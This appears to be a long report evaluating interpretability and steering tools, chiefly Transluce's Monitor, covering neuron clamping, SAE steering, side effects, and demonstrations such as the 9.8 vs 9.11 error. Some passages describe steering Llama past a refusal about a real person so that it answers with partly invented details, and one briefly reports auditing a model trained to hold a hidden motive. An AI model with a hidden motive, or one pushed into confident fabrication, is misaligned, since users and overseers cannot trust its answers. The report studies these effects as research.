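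Later layers may also compensate for the clamp. If they normally dampen a concept that becomes too strong, or fill in for a missing one, the user will see a smaller effect than the clamp would otherwise have had. So a clamp that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the neurons don't matter.

### Setting a neuron to zero or to its average

Monitor turns a neuron down by setting it to zero. The main alternative is to set it to its average over ordinary text. Suppose a neuron stays near 2.0 on almost everything and rises to 3.0 on text about rupees. Setting it to zero lowers it by 3.0 on a rupee token and by about 2.0 on other tokens, so most of the change has nothing to do with rupees. Setting it to its average of about 2.0 lowers it by about 1.0 on a rupee token and hardly changes it elsewhere.

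Clamping a neuron to its average activation works badly when the neuron is usually silent. If its activation is 4.0 on one token in ten and zero on the rest, the average is 0.4, a value it never takes. Clamping it to zero is better because that is its usual value.

It is unclear which case is more common among the neurons that Monitor's users turn down. Neuron activations in Llama can be positive or negative, so even a neuron that is always active may average close to zero, and the two methods would then give nearly the same result. The average also depends on the text, so a neuron that is active in chat conversations and mostly inactive on web pages has a different average for each.

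Transluce could store each neuron's average activation and let the user clamp the neuron to either zero or that average. If the answer changes with zero but not with the average, the user has probably moved the neuron away from its usual level and learned little about the concept.

### Golden Gate Claude and the dose

The best-known demonstration of steering used a single SAE feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic set this feature to a high value and let the public chat with the altered model for 24 hours.

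Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how a model replied after Anthropic changed one of its features. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to say that it looked like the bridge. Anthropic fairly called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, but the bridge came up in replies to most questions.

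The demonstration is hard to reproduce on a small model. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Monitor uses. A Neuronpedia search found one clear Eiffel Tower feature, in layer 15, whose strongest activation in the data was 4.77. Louapre first steered by adding the feature's direction, scaled by a coefficient, to the residual stream.

At coefficients below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and ability to follow instructions fell abruptly. The best coefficient was 8.5. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and wrote things like "E E E E E".

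The geometry explains why the range from no visible effect to frequent gibberish is so narrow. According to Louapre, the residual stream at layer 15 has a length of about 15. If the feature's direction is roughly perpendicular to the stream, adding 5 turns the stream by about 18 degrees, adding 8.5 by about 30, and adding 11 by about 36. The whole range therefore covers less than 20 degrees.

The right steering strength also depends on the prompt. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8.0 made the model claim to be a large metal structure, and 11.0 produced repetitive gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8.0 had no obvious effect, and 11.0 produced a clear mention of the tower. Monitor's default strength of 0.5 is likely to have the same problem because it doesn't change with the prompt, so a user who finds that it works on one prompt can't assume that it will work on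 the next.

Anthropic had used values of 5 to 10 times the feature's highest observed activation. For Louapre's feature, that would be about 25 to 50, but in his tests values above 20 almost always produced gibberish. He doesn't know why Anthropic could use such high values. Claude 3 Sonnet may tolerate larger changes because it is a bigger model, or the bridge feature may have been unusually good.

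### Loss of fluency

Louapre tested the best coefficient on 400 prompts and had a language model rate each answer's fluency from 0 to 2. The steered model averaged 0.78, while the ordinary model, which he instructed to mention the tower in every response, averaged 1.55. Much of the difference came from repetition, as 27 percent of the three-word sequences in the steered answers were repeats.

Louapre then tried clamping the feature at a fixed value instead of adding to it. The model mentioned the tower more often, and its fluency did not get worse. He suggests that clamping may counteract features that suppress the tower, though he didn't test this. Clamping also keeps the feature from rising further when it is already high and the model has just written about the tower. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, found that adding worked better on Gemma models, so the advantage of clamping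 may not be general.

Monitor also uses clamps, but on neurons. Repetition may be less of a problem when the clamp covers only the prompt, because the clamp then affects the reply only through attention. Louapre's change applied to every new word the model wrote, so each "E" came with another push towards "Eiffel".

Loss of fluency is the easiest side effect to notice. A user who sees "E E E E E" knows the strength is too high and lowers it. The other side effects can occur while the text still reads well.

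### Loss of general ability

Anthropic researchers tested whether steering makes a model less capable. They steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They then measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions.

Accuracy on MMLU was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell more steeply outside this range. PubMedQA gave similar results. All 29 features had roughly the same safe range, even though they covered subjects from ageism to Asian food. This suggests that the damage at high strengths depends mostly on how far steering pushes the model and only a little on which concept is steered.

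*Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus, 2024) lists a model's completions of "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different steering strengths for a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness". With no steering, the model gave several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a strength of 5, it gave one, with "she", and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it wrote about elementary school teachers and ended with "in't we?"

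The reply at strength 12 doesn't do the task and is partly ungrammatical. The reply at strength 5 is fluent, and the model still scores well on tests at that strength, but the reply no longer leaves the nurse's gender open, which neither a fluency rating nor MMLU would detect.

There seems to be no published measurement of how Monitor's default clamps affect Llama's scores on a general test. Users can check for themselves, but they need more questions than most would think to try. If a clamp spoils one in ten answers that Llama would otherwise get right, a user who tries five such questions has a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of seeing no damage. The user would need 29 such questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one spoiled answer.

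### Unwanted changes in related behaviour

The same study also measured off-target effects inside the safe range. The researchers scored social bias with BBQ, a question-answering test that covers nine kinds of bias, and political opinions with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. The clearest cases are these:

| Feature, steered from −5 to 5 | Change in the expected measure | Change in another measure |
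|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias +10% | age bias +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | anti-abortion answers +50% | anti-immigration answers +21.6% |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | anti-immigration answers +3.9% | not given |

The gender feature changed age bias more than gender bias, and the pro-life feature changed immigration answers over five times as much as the immigration feature did. Both labels reasonably described the text that activated the features. Anthropic concluded that the contexts that activate a feature don't reliably predict its effect on the output, and Arad and colleagues found the same.

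Surprisingly, turning up "Gender bias awareness" increased bias. Anthropic points out that its automatic labels describe the topic of a text and may not capture whether a feature pushes towards or away from something. The same applies to Transluce's labels, so a Monitor user who turns up a cluster about fairness could make Llama less fair.

Written instructions can have these side effects too. Durmus also instructed the model to hold various views on abortion and measured its answers on immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16 percent of the time when instructed to generally support abortion rights, and 51 percent when instructed to generally oppose abortion. This 35-point difference is larger than the pro-life feature's 21.6 points. The model seems to connect the two opinions, probably because people who hold one often hold the other, and both methods bring out the connection.

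That makes the off-target effect less worrying as a sign of damage, but a user who wanted to change only one opinion would still change both. The instructions also had erratic effects. With an instruction that strongly supported abortion rights, 41 percent of answers were anti-immigration, far more than with the milder version.

Steering the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3 percent and the age score by 17 percent, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The "Neutrality and impartiality" feature also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested only 29 of millions of features and estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. A feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, an even split, but it also raised anti-immigration answers by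 24 percentage points.

Later work on steering to reduce bias has had mixed results. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, found a direction for gender without labelled data and steered with a projection, which changes the part of the model's state that lies along that direction. They report precise control of the model's predictions and less gender bias. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, conclude that SAE features may help people identify a clinical model's problematic reliance on demographics, but that steering to reduce the bias is of marginal use on realistic tasks. The two papers studied different kinds of bias with different methods, so they don't contradict each other, but the healthcare result is more relevant to using such a tool in practice.

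### Steering compared with a written instruction

AxBench, the benchmark that found adding better than clamping, was also the first large comparison of steering with prompting. Wu and colleagues released it in January 2025 and tested steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

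$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

and it is zero if any rating is zero. A fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, and so does "E E E E E". On this scale, steering with SAE features scored about 0.2 and prompting about 0.9, according to Louapre's summary. Wu and colleagues concluded that steering was still far behind prompting and fine-tuning.

Louapre used the same scale for his Eiffel Tower feature on Llama. The steered model averaged 0.44 and the prompted model 1.67. The lowest score above zero is 1 (for ratings of 1, 1 and 1), so at least 56 percent of the steered answers scored zero, meaning they failed completely on the tower, the instruction or fluency. The highest score is 2, so at least 83 percent of the prompted model's answers scored above zero.

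The steered model wrote some good answers and many useless ones. Its ratings averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, but consistently mediocre answers could produce the same averages.

Someone who just wants Llama to talk about the Eiffel Tower should therefore ask it to. But most people use Monitor to find out whether certain neurons caused a particular answer, which an instruction can't test. A steering method that produces poor text can still be useful for this test, as long as the change is small enough for the rest of the model to work normally. The berry session would have been poor evidence if Llama had started responding to everything with gibberish, even if the gibberish had included "two".

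### Do smaller doses, better units and narrower edits help?

Defenders of steering reply that these results come from crude interventions, and that users can get the intended effect with much less damage by lowering the strength, picking better units and changing only the tokens that matter. The evidence supports parts of this argument.

Louapre's and Anthropic's results both show that smaller doses protect fluency and general ability. They don't remove off-target effects, since all the changes in the table above happened within the range where the model's test scores held up. Smaller doses may also be too weak to produce the intended effect, as the feature had no effect on Louapre's model at coefficients below 5.

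A weak activation may also represent something different from a strong one. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on that paper, argues that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. Labels usually come from the strongest activations, so clamping a unit to a low value may put it in a range that its label doesn't describe.

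There is some direct evidence that a neuron's effect can depend on how strongly it is activated. In *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, one neuron in Gemma-2-2B promoted entity names over generic words only within a narrow band of activation, and only by about 0.1 to 0.15 in the model's raw scores. Outside the band, saturation and the reactions of later layers hid the effect. This is a single neuron, and the post describes its results as highly experimental, but a user who sets a neuron to half its quantile can't know whether that value falls inside such a band.

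Choosing better units to steer has the strongest support. Arad and colleagues raised AxBench ratings by filtering on output scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAE steering nearly level with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, on AxBench by using a supervised pipeline to choose and label the features. They call this a partial rebuttal of Wu and colleagues. They also found that features didn't need to be very sparse for steering to work, which is mildly encouraging for steering neurons, since they are usually active much more often than SAE features.

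However, a supervised pipeline requires the concept to be specified in advance, and Monitor's user typically starts with two words in a search box. AxBench's three ratings also wouldn't detect a feature that made the model write perfectly about gender but become more biased about age. These results therefore show that better units give better answers about the concept, but we don't know whether they have fewer side effects.

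Choosing units well seems to help more than adding more of them. Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower and steered eight of them together across four layers, using an optimiser to tune a separate coefficient for each. This worked only marginally better than steering one good feature. Monitor changes 50 neurons at the same strength with no tuning. However, neurons are weaker units than SAE features, so changing one neuron would probably not be enough.

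The most relevant study of neurons is again *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, which tests better-chosen neurons and a narrower edit together. The method takes two prompts that differ slightly and lead to different next words. It ranks each neuron by the difference in its activation between the prompts multiplied by the gradient of the model's score. It then moves the top neurons towards their values on the other prompt, at the last token only:

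$$a_i' = a_i + \alpha\,(a_i^{\text{other}} - a_i)$$

This switched the model to the other prompt's continuation in 75 percent of runs, and in late layers as few as five neurons were enough. The effect grew steadily until $\alpha$ reached 1, where each neuron takes exactly the value it had on the other prompt, and then levelled off.

This avoids two of the problems with Monitor's rule. At $\alpha = 1$ each neuron takes a value that the model produced, and the edit leaves the other prompt tokens alone. But the test measured only the choice of a single next word, which gives little evidence about whether a longer reply would stay fluent or whether other behaviour would change. The user also has to write a second prompt, and Monitor's users usually have only the question that went wrong.

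Monitor already lets users choose which tokens to edit, so they can try a narrower edit. In a 20-token prompt, turning up 50 neurons on every token changes up to 1,000 activations, while turning them up on one token changes at most 50. For the berry question, the natural edit would be to turn down the currency neurons only on "rs". If Llama still answers "two", the explanation about rupees becomes more convincing, because the edit touched only the supposedly ambiguous word.

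Knowing which token to edit is difficult. In Zahedi and colleagues' Dallas example, a user who edited only the last token would probably have concluded that Texas played no part in the answer. Applying the same clamp to each token in turn would avoid this mistake but would require one run per token.

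## What did Monitor show in its makers' own test cases?

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe three demonstrations in *Monitor*, the report Transluce published with the tool. They corrected a wrong answer, got Llama to answer a question it had declined, and changed what two named characters were. Only the first includes a test on a large set of prompts.

### 9.8 and 9.11

When Meng and colleagues asked Llama to compare 9.8 with 9.11, it said that 9.8 was smaller. Monitor's AI linter showed clusters about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Gravity is linked to 9.8 because falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, but that doesn't explain the mistake. The other two clusters could explain it, because the date 9/11 comes after 9/8 and verse 9:11 comes after 9:8.

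The clusters alone don't show much, because Monitor finds so many. Dasdan and colleagues got 286 to 755 clusters per moral prompt, averaging 575. A short question about two numbers probably produces fewer, but a user would still have many cluster names to choose from.

Meng and colleagues therefore tested the Bible explanation by changing the neurons. They wrote 1,280 comparisons from 20 whole numbers, four choices for each of the two decimal parts, two question templates and both orders of the numbers (20 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2). They then set groups of neurons to zero and counted the correct answers:

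| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Combined set | 79% in the report's table, 77% in its text |

The two figures for the combined set differ by about 26 comparisons. The Bible neurons alone cut the error rate from 45 percent to 24 percent, and the combined set did at most three percentage points better by either figure.

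This is much better evidence than the berry session because it has a control and many prompts. If the 1,280 comparisons were independent, the standard error of the 55 percent would be about 1.4 points, so a gain of 21 points would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparisons share 16 pairs of decimal parts, so we can't be as confident that the gain would be this large for other decimals.

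However, Llama's starting accuracy of 55 percent doesn't fit the Bible explanation well. If Llama read the numbers as verses, it would get nearly every pair like 9.8 and 9.11 wrong and score close to zero. Its score is closer to that of a model that always chose the first number mentioned, which would get exactly 50 percent because each pair appears in both orders. The 55 percent could also be an average of one template that Llama nearly always gets right and another that it nearly always gets wrong. Accuracy for each template and each order would show which explanation is right.

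### Why did zeroing the Bible neurons help?

Meng and colleagues offer three other explanations for their result. Irrelevant neurons might interfere with Llama's answers in general, so that silencing any of them would help. The neurons might be polysemantic, and their labels might miss the meaning that matters. For example, a neuron labelled for Bible verses might respond to any two numbers with punctuation between them. The choice of neurons might also be overfitted to the evaluation set and work only on these comparisons.

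The random control doesn't rule out general distraction, because most of 500 random neurons are probably close to zero on any prompt, so setting them to zero changes very little. A cluster about climbing is a better control, because American climbing grades run 5.9, 5.10, 5.11 and so put 11 above 9, as Bible verses do. Zeroing that cluster made no significant difference, which suggests that silencing an irrelevant cluster isn't enough, even when its numbers follow the same order. But Llama has thousands of neurons with Bible labels and probably far fewer with climbing labels, so the climbing edit may have been weaker.

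A stronger experiment would pair each Bible neuron with a control neuron from the same layer that has a similar activation on these prompts and an unrelated label. If zeroing the control neurons also raised accuracy to about 76 percent, general distraction would be the better explanation.

To test whether the neurons are polysemantic, Monitor's makers could ask Llama which of two verses comes later, then ask similar questions about software versions and times of day. If the neurons represent only verse order, zeroing them should make Llama worse at the verse questions without affecting its other answers. If zeroing them affects all three kinds of question, the neurons' label is too narrow.

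Monitor's makers could check for overfitting by choosing the neurons in advance and then testing the edit on new numbers. These should include pairs such as 9.1 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger. If the evaluation set contained only pairs like 9.8 and 9.11, an edit that just made Llama choose the shorter number would seem to improve its arithmetic, even though it would make Llama worse on pairs like 9.1 and 9.85.

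### Later work on the same error

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) tested the same Llama model on "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" and found that the error depends on the prompt's format. Llama was always wrong with "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, but always right with only "Answer:" after the question.

Sandoval then copied the attention output at layer 10 from the correct run into the wrong one, and Llama gave the right answer. Copying in the other direction produced the error. Copying the output of layer 10's feed-forward network, which contains the neurons, did not fix the error. Monitor doesn't show attention heads, so if Sandoval is right, its users can't see the part of the model where this repair works.

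Sandoval also installed Monitor's code and used it to compare neurons on the "9.11" tokens in a format that worked and one that failed. The differences were small. The most active neuron in his table had an activation of 1.68 in the working format and 1.80 in the failing one. When he steered eight neurons towards their values in the working format, the answer didn't improve. This suggests that a few neurons are unlikely to explain why the format matters. It doesn't contradict the Bible result, because Meng and colleagues changed hundreds of neurons and chose them differently.

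The paper has serious weaknesses. Sandoval reports 1,000 trials at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so the trials mostly repeat a single observation. He gives the chat format's error rate as 95 percent in one place and 100 percent in another. A table of other models lists error rates such as 85 percent from ten runs each, which is impossible with ten runs. He also claims that only even-numbered attention heads can make the repair, although heads are numbered arbitrarily. The claim that the format matters is easy to check and more believable than the rest.

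Sandoval also tried five pairs of numbers, and the repair worked on only one of them, 9.8 and 9.11. Llama never made the error on three of the other pairs, including 8.7 and 8.12. This weakens the Bible explanation, since 8:7 and 8:12 look as much like verses as 9:8 and 9:11 do.

It is also a problem for the simplest rival explanation. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to how models split numbers into tokens. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", so the model compares 11 with the 8 or 9 at the end of the other number. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked 9.11 over 9.8 and wrote that 11 is greater than 8. A model that always compared decimals this way would also fail on 8.7 and 8.12.

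These explanations could each be partly true. In verses, dates and software versions, 11 does come after 8, so neurons for any of them might make Llama more likely to compare the last tokens as whole numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives some support to the idea that something interferes with the answer. A simple classifier could identify the larger of two numbers from the models' internal states, but the models themselves were right only 50 to 70 percent of the time when the numbers were in different notations. If Llama also represents the correct comparison internally, zeroing some neurons could let that comparison determine its answer. That could explain why the edit helped, but it wouldn't show that the Bible had anything to do with it.

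### Who is Nicholas Carlini?

In the second demonstration, Llama declined to identify Nicholas Carlini, who is known for his research on the security of machine learning, even though neurons related to cybersecurity were active. After Meng and colleagues turned down neurons related to not knowing, Llama answered and added a detail about poker.

The cybersecurity neurons are the more interesting part of this result. The name contains no words about computers, so the neurons can't simply be responding to such words in the prompt. However, Dasdan and colleagues worked out from Monitor's released code that the default list covers every token of the conversation, including the model's reply. A user should therefore check that the neurons fire on the name and not on something Llama wrote afterwards. If they fire on the name, Llama probably associates Carlini with the right field.

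Llama's answer after steering is harder to interpret, because turning down "don't know" neurons could make it answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied this kind of refusal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They found SAE features that fired almost only on known entities and others that fired almost only on unknown ones.

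Ferrando and colleagues tested the smaller Gemma model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights, which is the closest match to what Meng and colleagues did, made refusals much rarer. Most of the extra answers were presumably invented, because the model had got facts about these entities wrong. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when Ferrando's team strengthened the "known" feature. The effects in Llama-3.1-8B were similar but weaker.

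Still, turning down the "unknown" feature might help Llama retrieve facts it has, as well as making it more willing to guess. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the feature reduces the attention that later heads pay to the name, and some of these heads retrieve facts about it. The answer about Carlini may mix recall and guessing, since it gave a correct field and an invented hobby.

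Later work makes the first possibility look more serious. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which adapts this line of research to Polish, reports that steering can suppress a model's "I don't know" as easily as produce it. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering towards refusal on 400 questions about unknown entities. The model admitted not knowing in 316 answers, up from 132, so the original effect was real. But the original scoring rule, which looked for particular phrases, counted 369 of the same steered answers as refusals. Tests of Monitor's "don't know" neurons should therefore rely on reading the answers rather than counting phrases.

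Meng and colleagues could help settle the Carlini case by applying the same clamp to questions about 20 invented people and 20 real but fairly obscure ones. If Llama wrote equally confident biographies for both groups, the fact that it answered about Carlini would be little evidence that it knew about him. They could then check the details about the real people. If there are 20 likely professions and Llama is guessing, it should get about one of the 20 people right, so 12 correct professions would be good evidence of knowledge. Until someone runs this test, anything Llama says about a real person under this kind of steering is best treated as a guess.

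### Alice and Bob

In the third demonstration, Meng and colleagues changed two characters separately within one prompt, editing one token for each name so that Alice became a fish and Bob became a bird.

The two edits act as controls for each other. If strengthening fish neurons made Llama write about fish in general, as the Golden Gate feature made Claude write about the bridge, Bob might well have become a fish too. He didn't, so the edit at each name seems to have affected only that character. This agrees with Zahedi and colleagues' result from swapping Texas for California at the "Dallas" token, where later tokens also used information stored at an earlier one.

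One success doesn't show that this works reliably. If the edits only put a fish and a bird into the text and Llama assigned them to the characters at random, the right pairing would still appear half the time. Five correct results in a row would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so a handful of runs with different names and animals, including the same animals swapped, would make the demonstration much stronger.

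The example also doesn't explain anything about Llama's normal behaviour, since there was no mistake to diagnose. Writing "Alice is a fish" in the prompt would have had the same effect on the story.

### Outside users

In a comment on Transluce's founding letter, the person who got Llama to count the letters in "berry" pointed out that the fix resembled the one for 9.8 and 9.11. In both cases, the model seemed to give a piece of text a second meaning. The commenter also said they had been trying for a while to debug letter-counting errors with SAEs before it worked in Monitor. That is encouraging for Monitor, but we are hearing about the attempt that succeeded.

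A user can test the rupee explanation without any tool by asking "How many times does the letter r appear in berry?", which doesn't suggest money. If Llama still answers zero, the abbreviation "rs" probably didn't cause the error.

Dasdan and colleagues instead used Monitor to collect data. They wrote scripts that typed each moral prompt into the website and saved the lists of neurons and clusters. The service was unstable under this traffic, so they kept only one response per prompt for each type of list. The two lists for a prompt come from different responses, which makes them hard to compare.

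In the trolley prompts, changing how the trolley was diverted reordered the eight top-ranked neurons more than changing who the people were. The average distance from the standard version was 262 for the first change and 233 for the second, where a larger distance means more reordering. Dasdan and colleagues didn't test whether this difference was statistically significant. They also report that the high rank of ethics labels on trolley prompts depends partly on how they classify a single neuron.

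Llama recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 trolley responses, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. Dasdan and colleagues did not change any activations, so it remains to be tested whether clamping the neurons about levers or rails changes these answers. That test would need several responses per prompt to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

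## How do later interfaces differ from Monitor?

Monitor works on one model, shows only neurons, and lists them without showing how they affect each other. Later tools drop some of these limits, and a few replace the list of labels with text that a model generates directly from an activation. PatchLens, ELIA and a Harvard dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates about its user are designed mostly to make such displays readable for newcomers.

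### Neuronpedia

For its first few months, Neuronpedia was partly a game. Players wrote descriptions of GPT-2 neurons, a language model scored them, and there were leaderboards and an item shop. Lin reports that players submitted more than 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The game served only one research question, so in early 2024 Neuronpedia dropped it and became a platform where researchers publish and examine units from many models.

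Since March 2025, anyone has been able to run a copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and data. The public site covered 11 models then. In October 2026 it listed about 40, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and most of its releases were sets of SAE features or similar units.

Each feature has a page showing the passages that activate it most strongly, the tokens it promotes most, how often it fires, and a box for testing new text. The list of promoted tokens gives information that Monitor's labels leave out. For example, a user could see the hair words in this list for Arad and colleagues' messy-hair feature.

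Neuronpedia also lets users steer chat and reasoning models, using either a listed feature or a direction they supply. Users can set the steering strength and the random seed. Fixing the seed makes it easier to tell an effect of steering from ordinary variation between replies.

Neuronpedia's 2026 additions go beyond features. HeadVis lets users browse attention heads, which Monitor leaves out. The Jacobian Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic released, produced the readings of "Texas" in the Dallas example. The Assistant Axis, from Lu and colleagues in Anthropic's fellows programme, is for monitoring and stabilising a chatbot's overall character, while Monitor's labels concern individual concepts in a conversation. Neuronpedia hosts these tools but doesn't vouch for their results, and most of the newest ones come from Anthropic, which helps fund Neuronpedia.

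### Circuit graphs

A circuit graph shows which features inside a model influenced which others while it processed one prompt. To make one, researchers train a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then run the prompt, estimate how much each active feature contributed to every later one and to the answer, and remove the weak links. The user sees the remaining features as points connected by lines.

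*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* gives a formula for the weight of a link from a source unit $s$ to a target unit $t$:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{a_s \cdot \partial a_t / \partial a_s}{a_t} \times \text{attribution}_t$$

If the source has an activation of 2 and the target's activation rises by 0.6 for each unit of source activation, the source accounts for 1.2 of the target's activation. If the target's total activation is 3.0 and its attribution to the answer is 0.5, the link is assigned 40 percent of that attribution, or 0.2.

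On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma-2-2B has two paths from Dallas to features for saying "Austin", one through features for Texas and one direct. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe both paths in a review of this research. Monitor's attribution list could include neurons for all three concepts, but it wouldn't show that only one path goes through Texas.

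The graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing a feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, swapping Texas for California as Zahedi and colleagues did in Gemma, and got the same result. Šekrst and Geld add that the features belong to the transcoder, so a graph describes the real model only as far as the transcoder imitates it well.

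Lindsey and colleagues also note that whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce appears in the graph as "error nodes", and there are often too many of these to trace the important paths. They add that each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. In the graphs, addition appears instead as a set of features for particular combinations of inputs, probably because training a transcoder preserves information but not geometry.

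Neuronpedia had more than 7,000 graphs when the review appeared. This is a sign of interest, but we can't infer from the count how many anyone tested by intervening.

### Are neurons good enough for circuits?

Transluce built Monitor on neurons when most researchers thought SAE features were better units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also from Transluce, tests this belief with unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model has to continue with "does" or "do". The researchers ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and kept the top ones as the circuit. On 40 new pairs, they set everything outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. They also tested removing only the circuit.

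With about 200 neurons, the results were nearly perfect on both tests, and neurons needed no larger circuits than SAE features did. Two changes produced this result. First, the researchers built circuits from the neurons' own activations. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output of the feed-forward layer, which mixes all the neurons together and which earlier comparisons had used. Second, they replaced the usual attribution method with RelP, which treats the gates, the attention weights and the normalisation as constants when computing the gradient. This avoids many of the flat regions that can distort Monitor's attributions, and it needs one backward pass instead of ten. However, RelP misses any effect a neuron has by changing where the model attends.

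The researchers then traced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a Dallas question, using Monitor's labels. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels, which fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction in the way the group's name suggests. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capital of a different state. In a set of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23, labeled 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals', switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

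This is some of the best evidence that Transluce's labels can lead to neurons that matter, and it weakens the objection that neurons are the wrong unit. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and their explanation leaves out the other 234, which make up 91 percent of the circuit. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that both the clustering and the descriptions need to improve. Even a small circuit may be hard to read, since 200 polysemantic neurons could control verb agreement without anyone understanding what each one does.

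### Natural Language Autoencoders

Monitor shows labels that a model wrote long before the conversation, whereas a Natural Language Autoencoder writes a new description for each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the residual stream at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor takes only those paragraphs as input and outputs an estimate of the original vector.

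If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

At each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions for a batch of activations. The reconstructor then learns by regression to reproduce the original activations more accurately. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that led to a smaller reconstruction error.

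This objective doesn't require readable English, so two further measures keep the text legible. Before joint training, both copies learn from summaries Claude wrote of the text leading up to each token. During joint training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from the style of those summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is exact. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the joint training, so text that summarises the input was enough to reach roughly half of the final score.

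The researchers could also steer the model by editing a description. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit details to mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the next line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though some of the lines were odd.

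Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that the company had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated auditor found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with these descriptions, compared with under 3 percent without them.

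### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text the model was reading. Another named a historical source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", and the rate stayed roughly flat through training.

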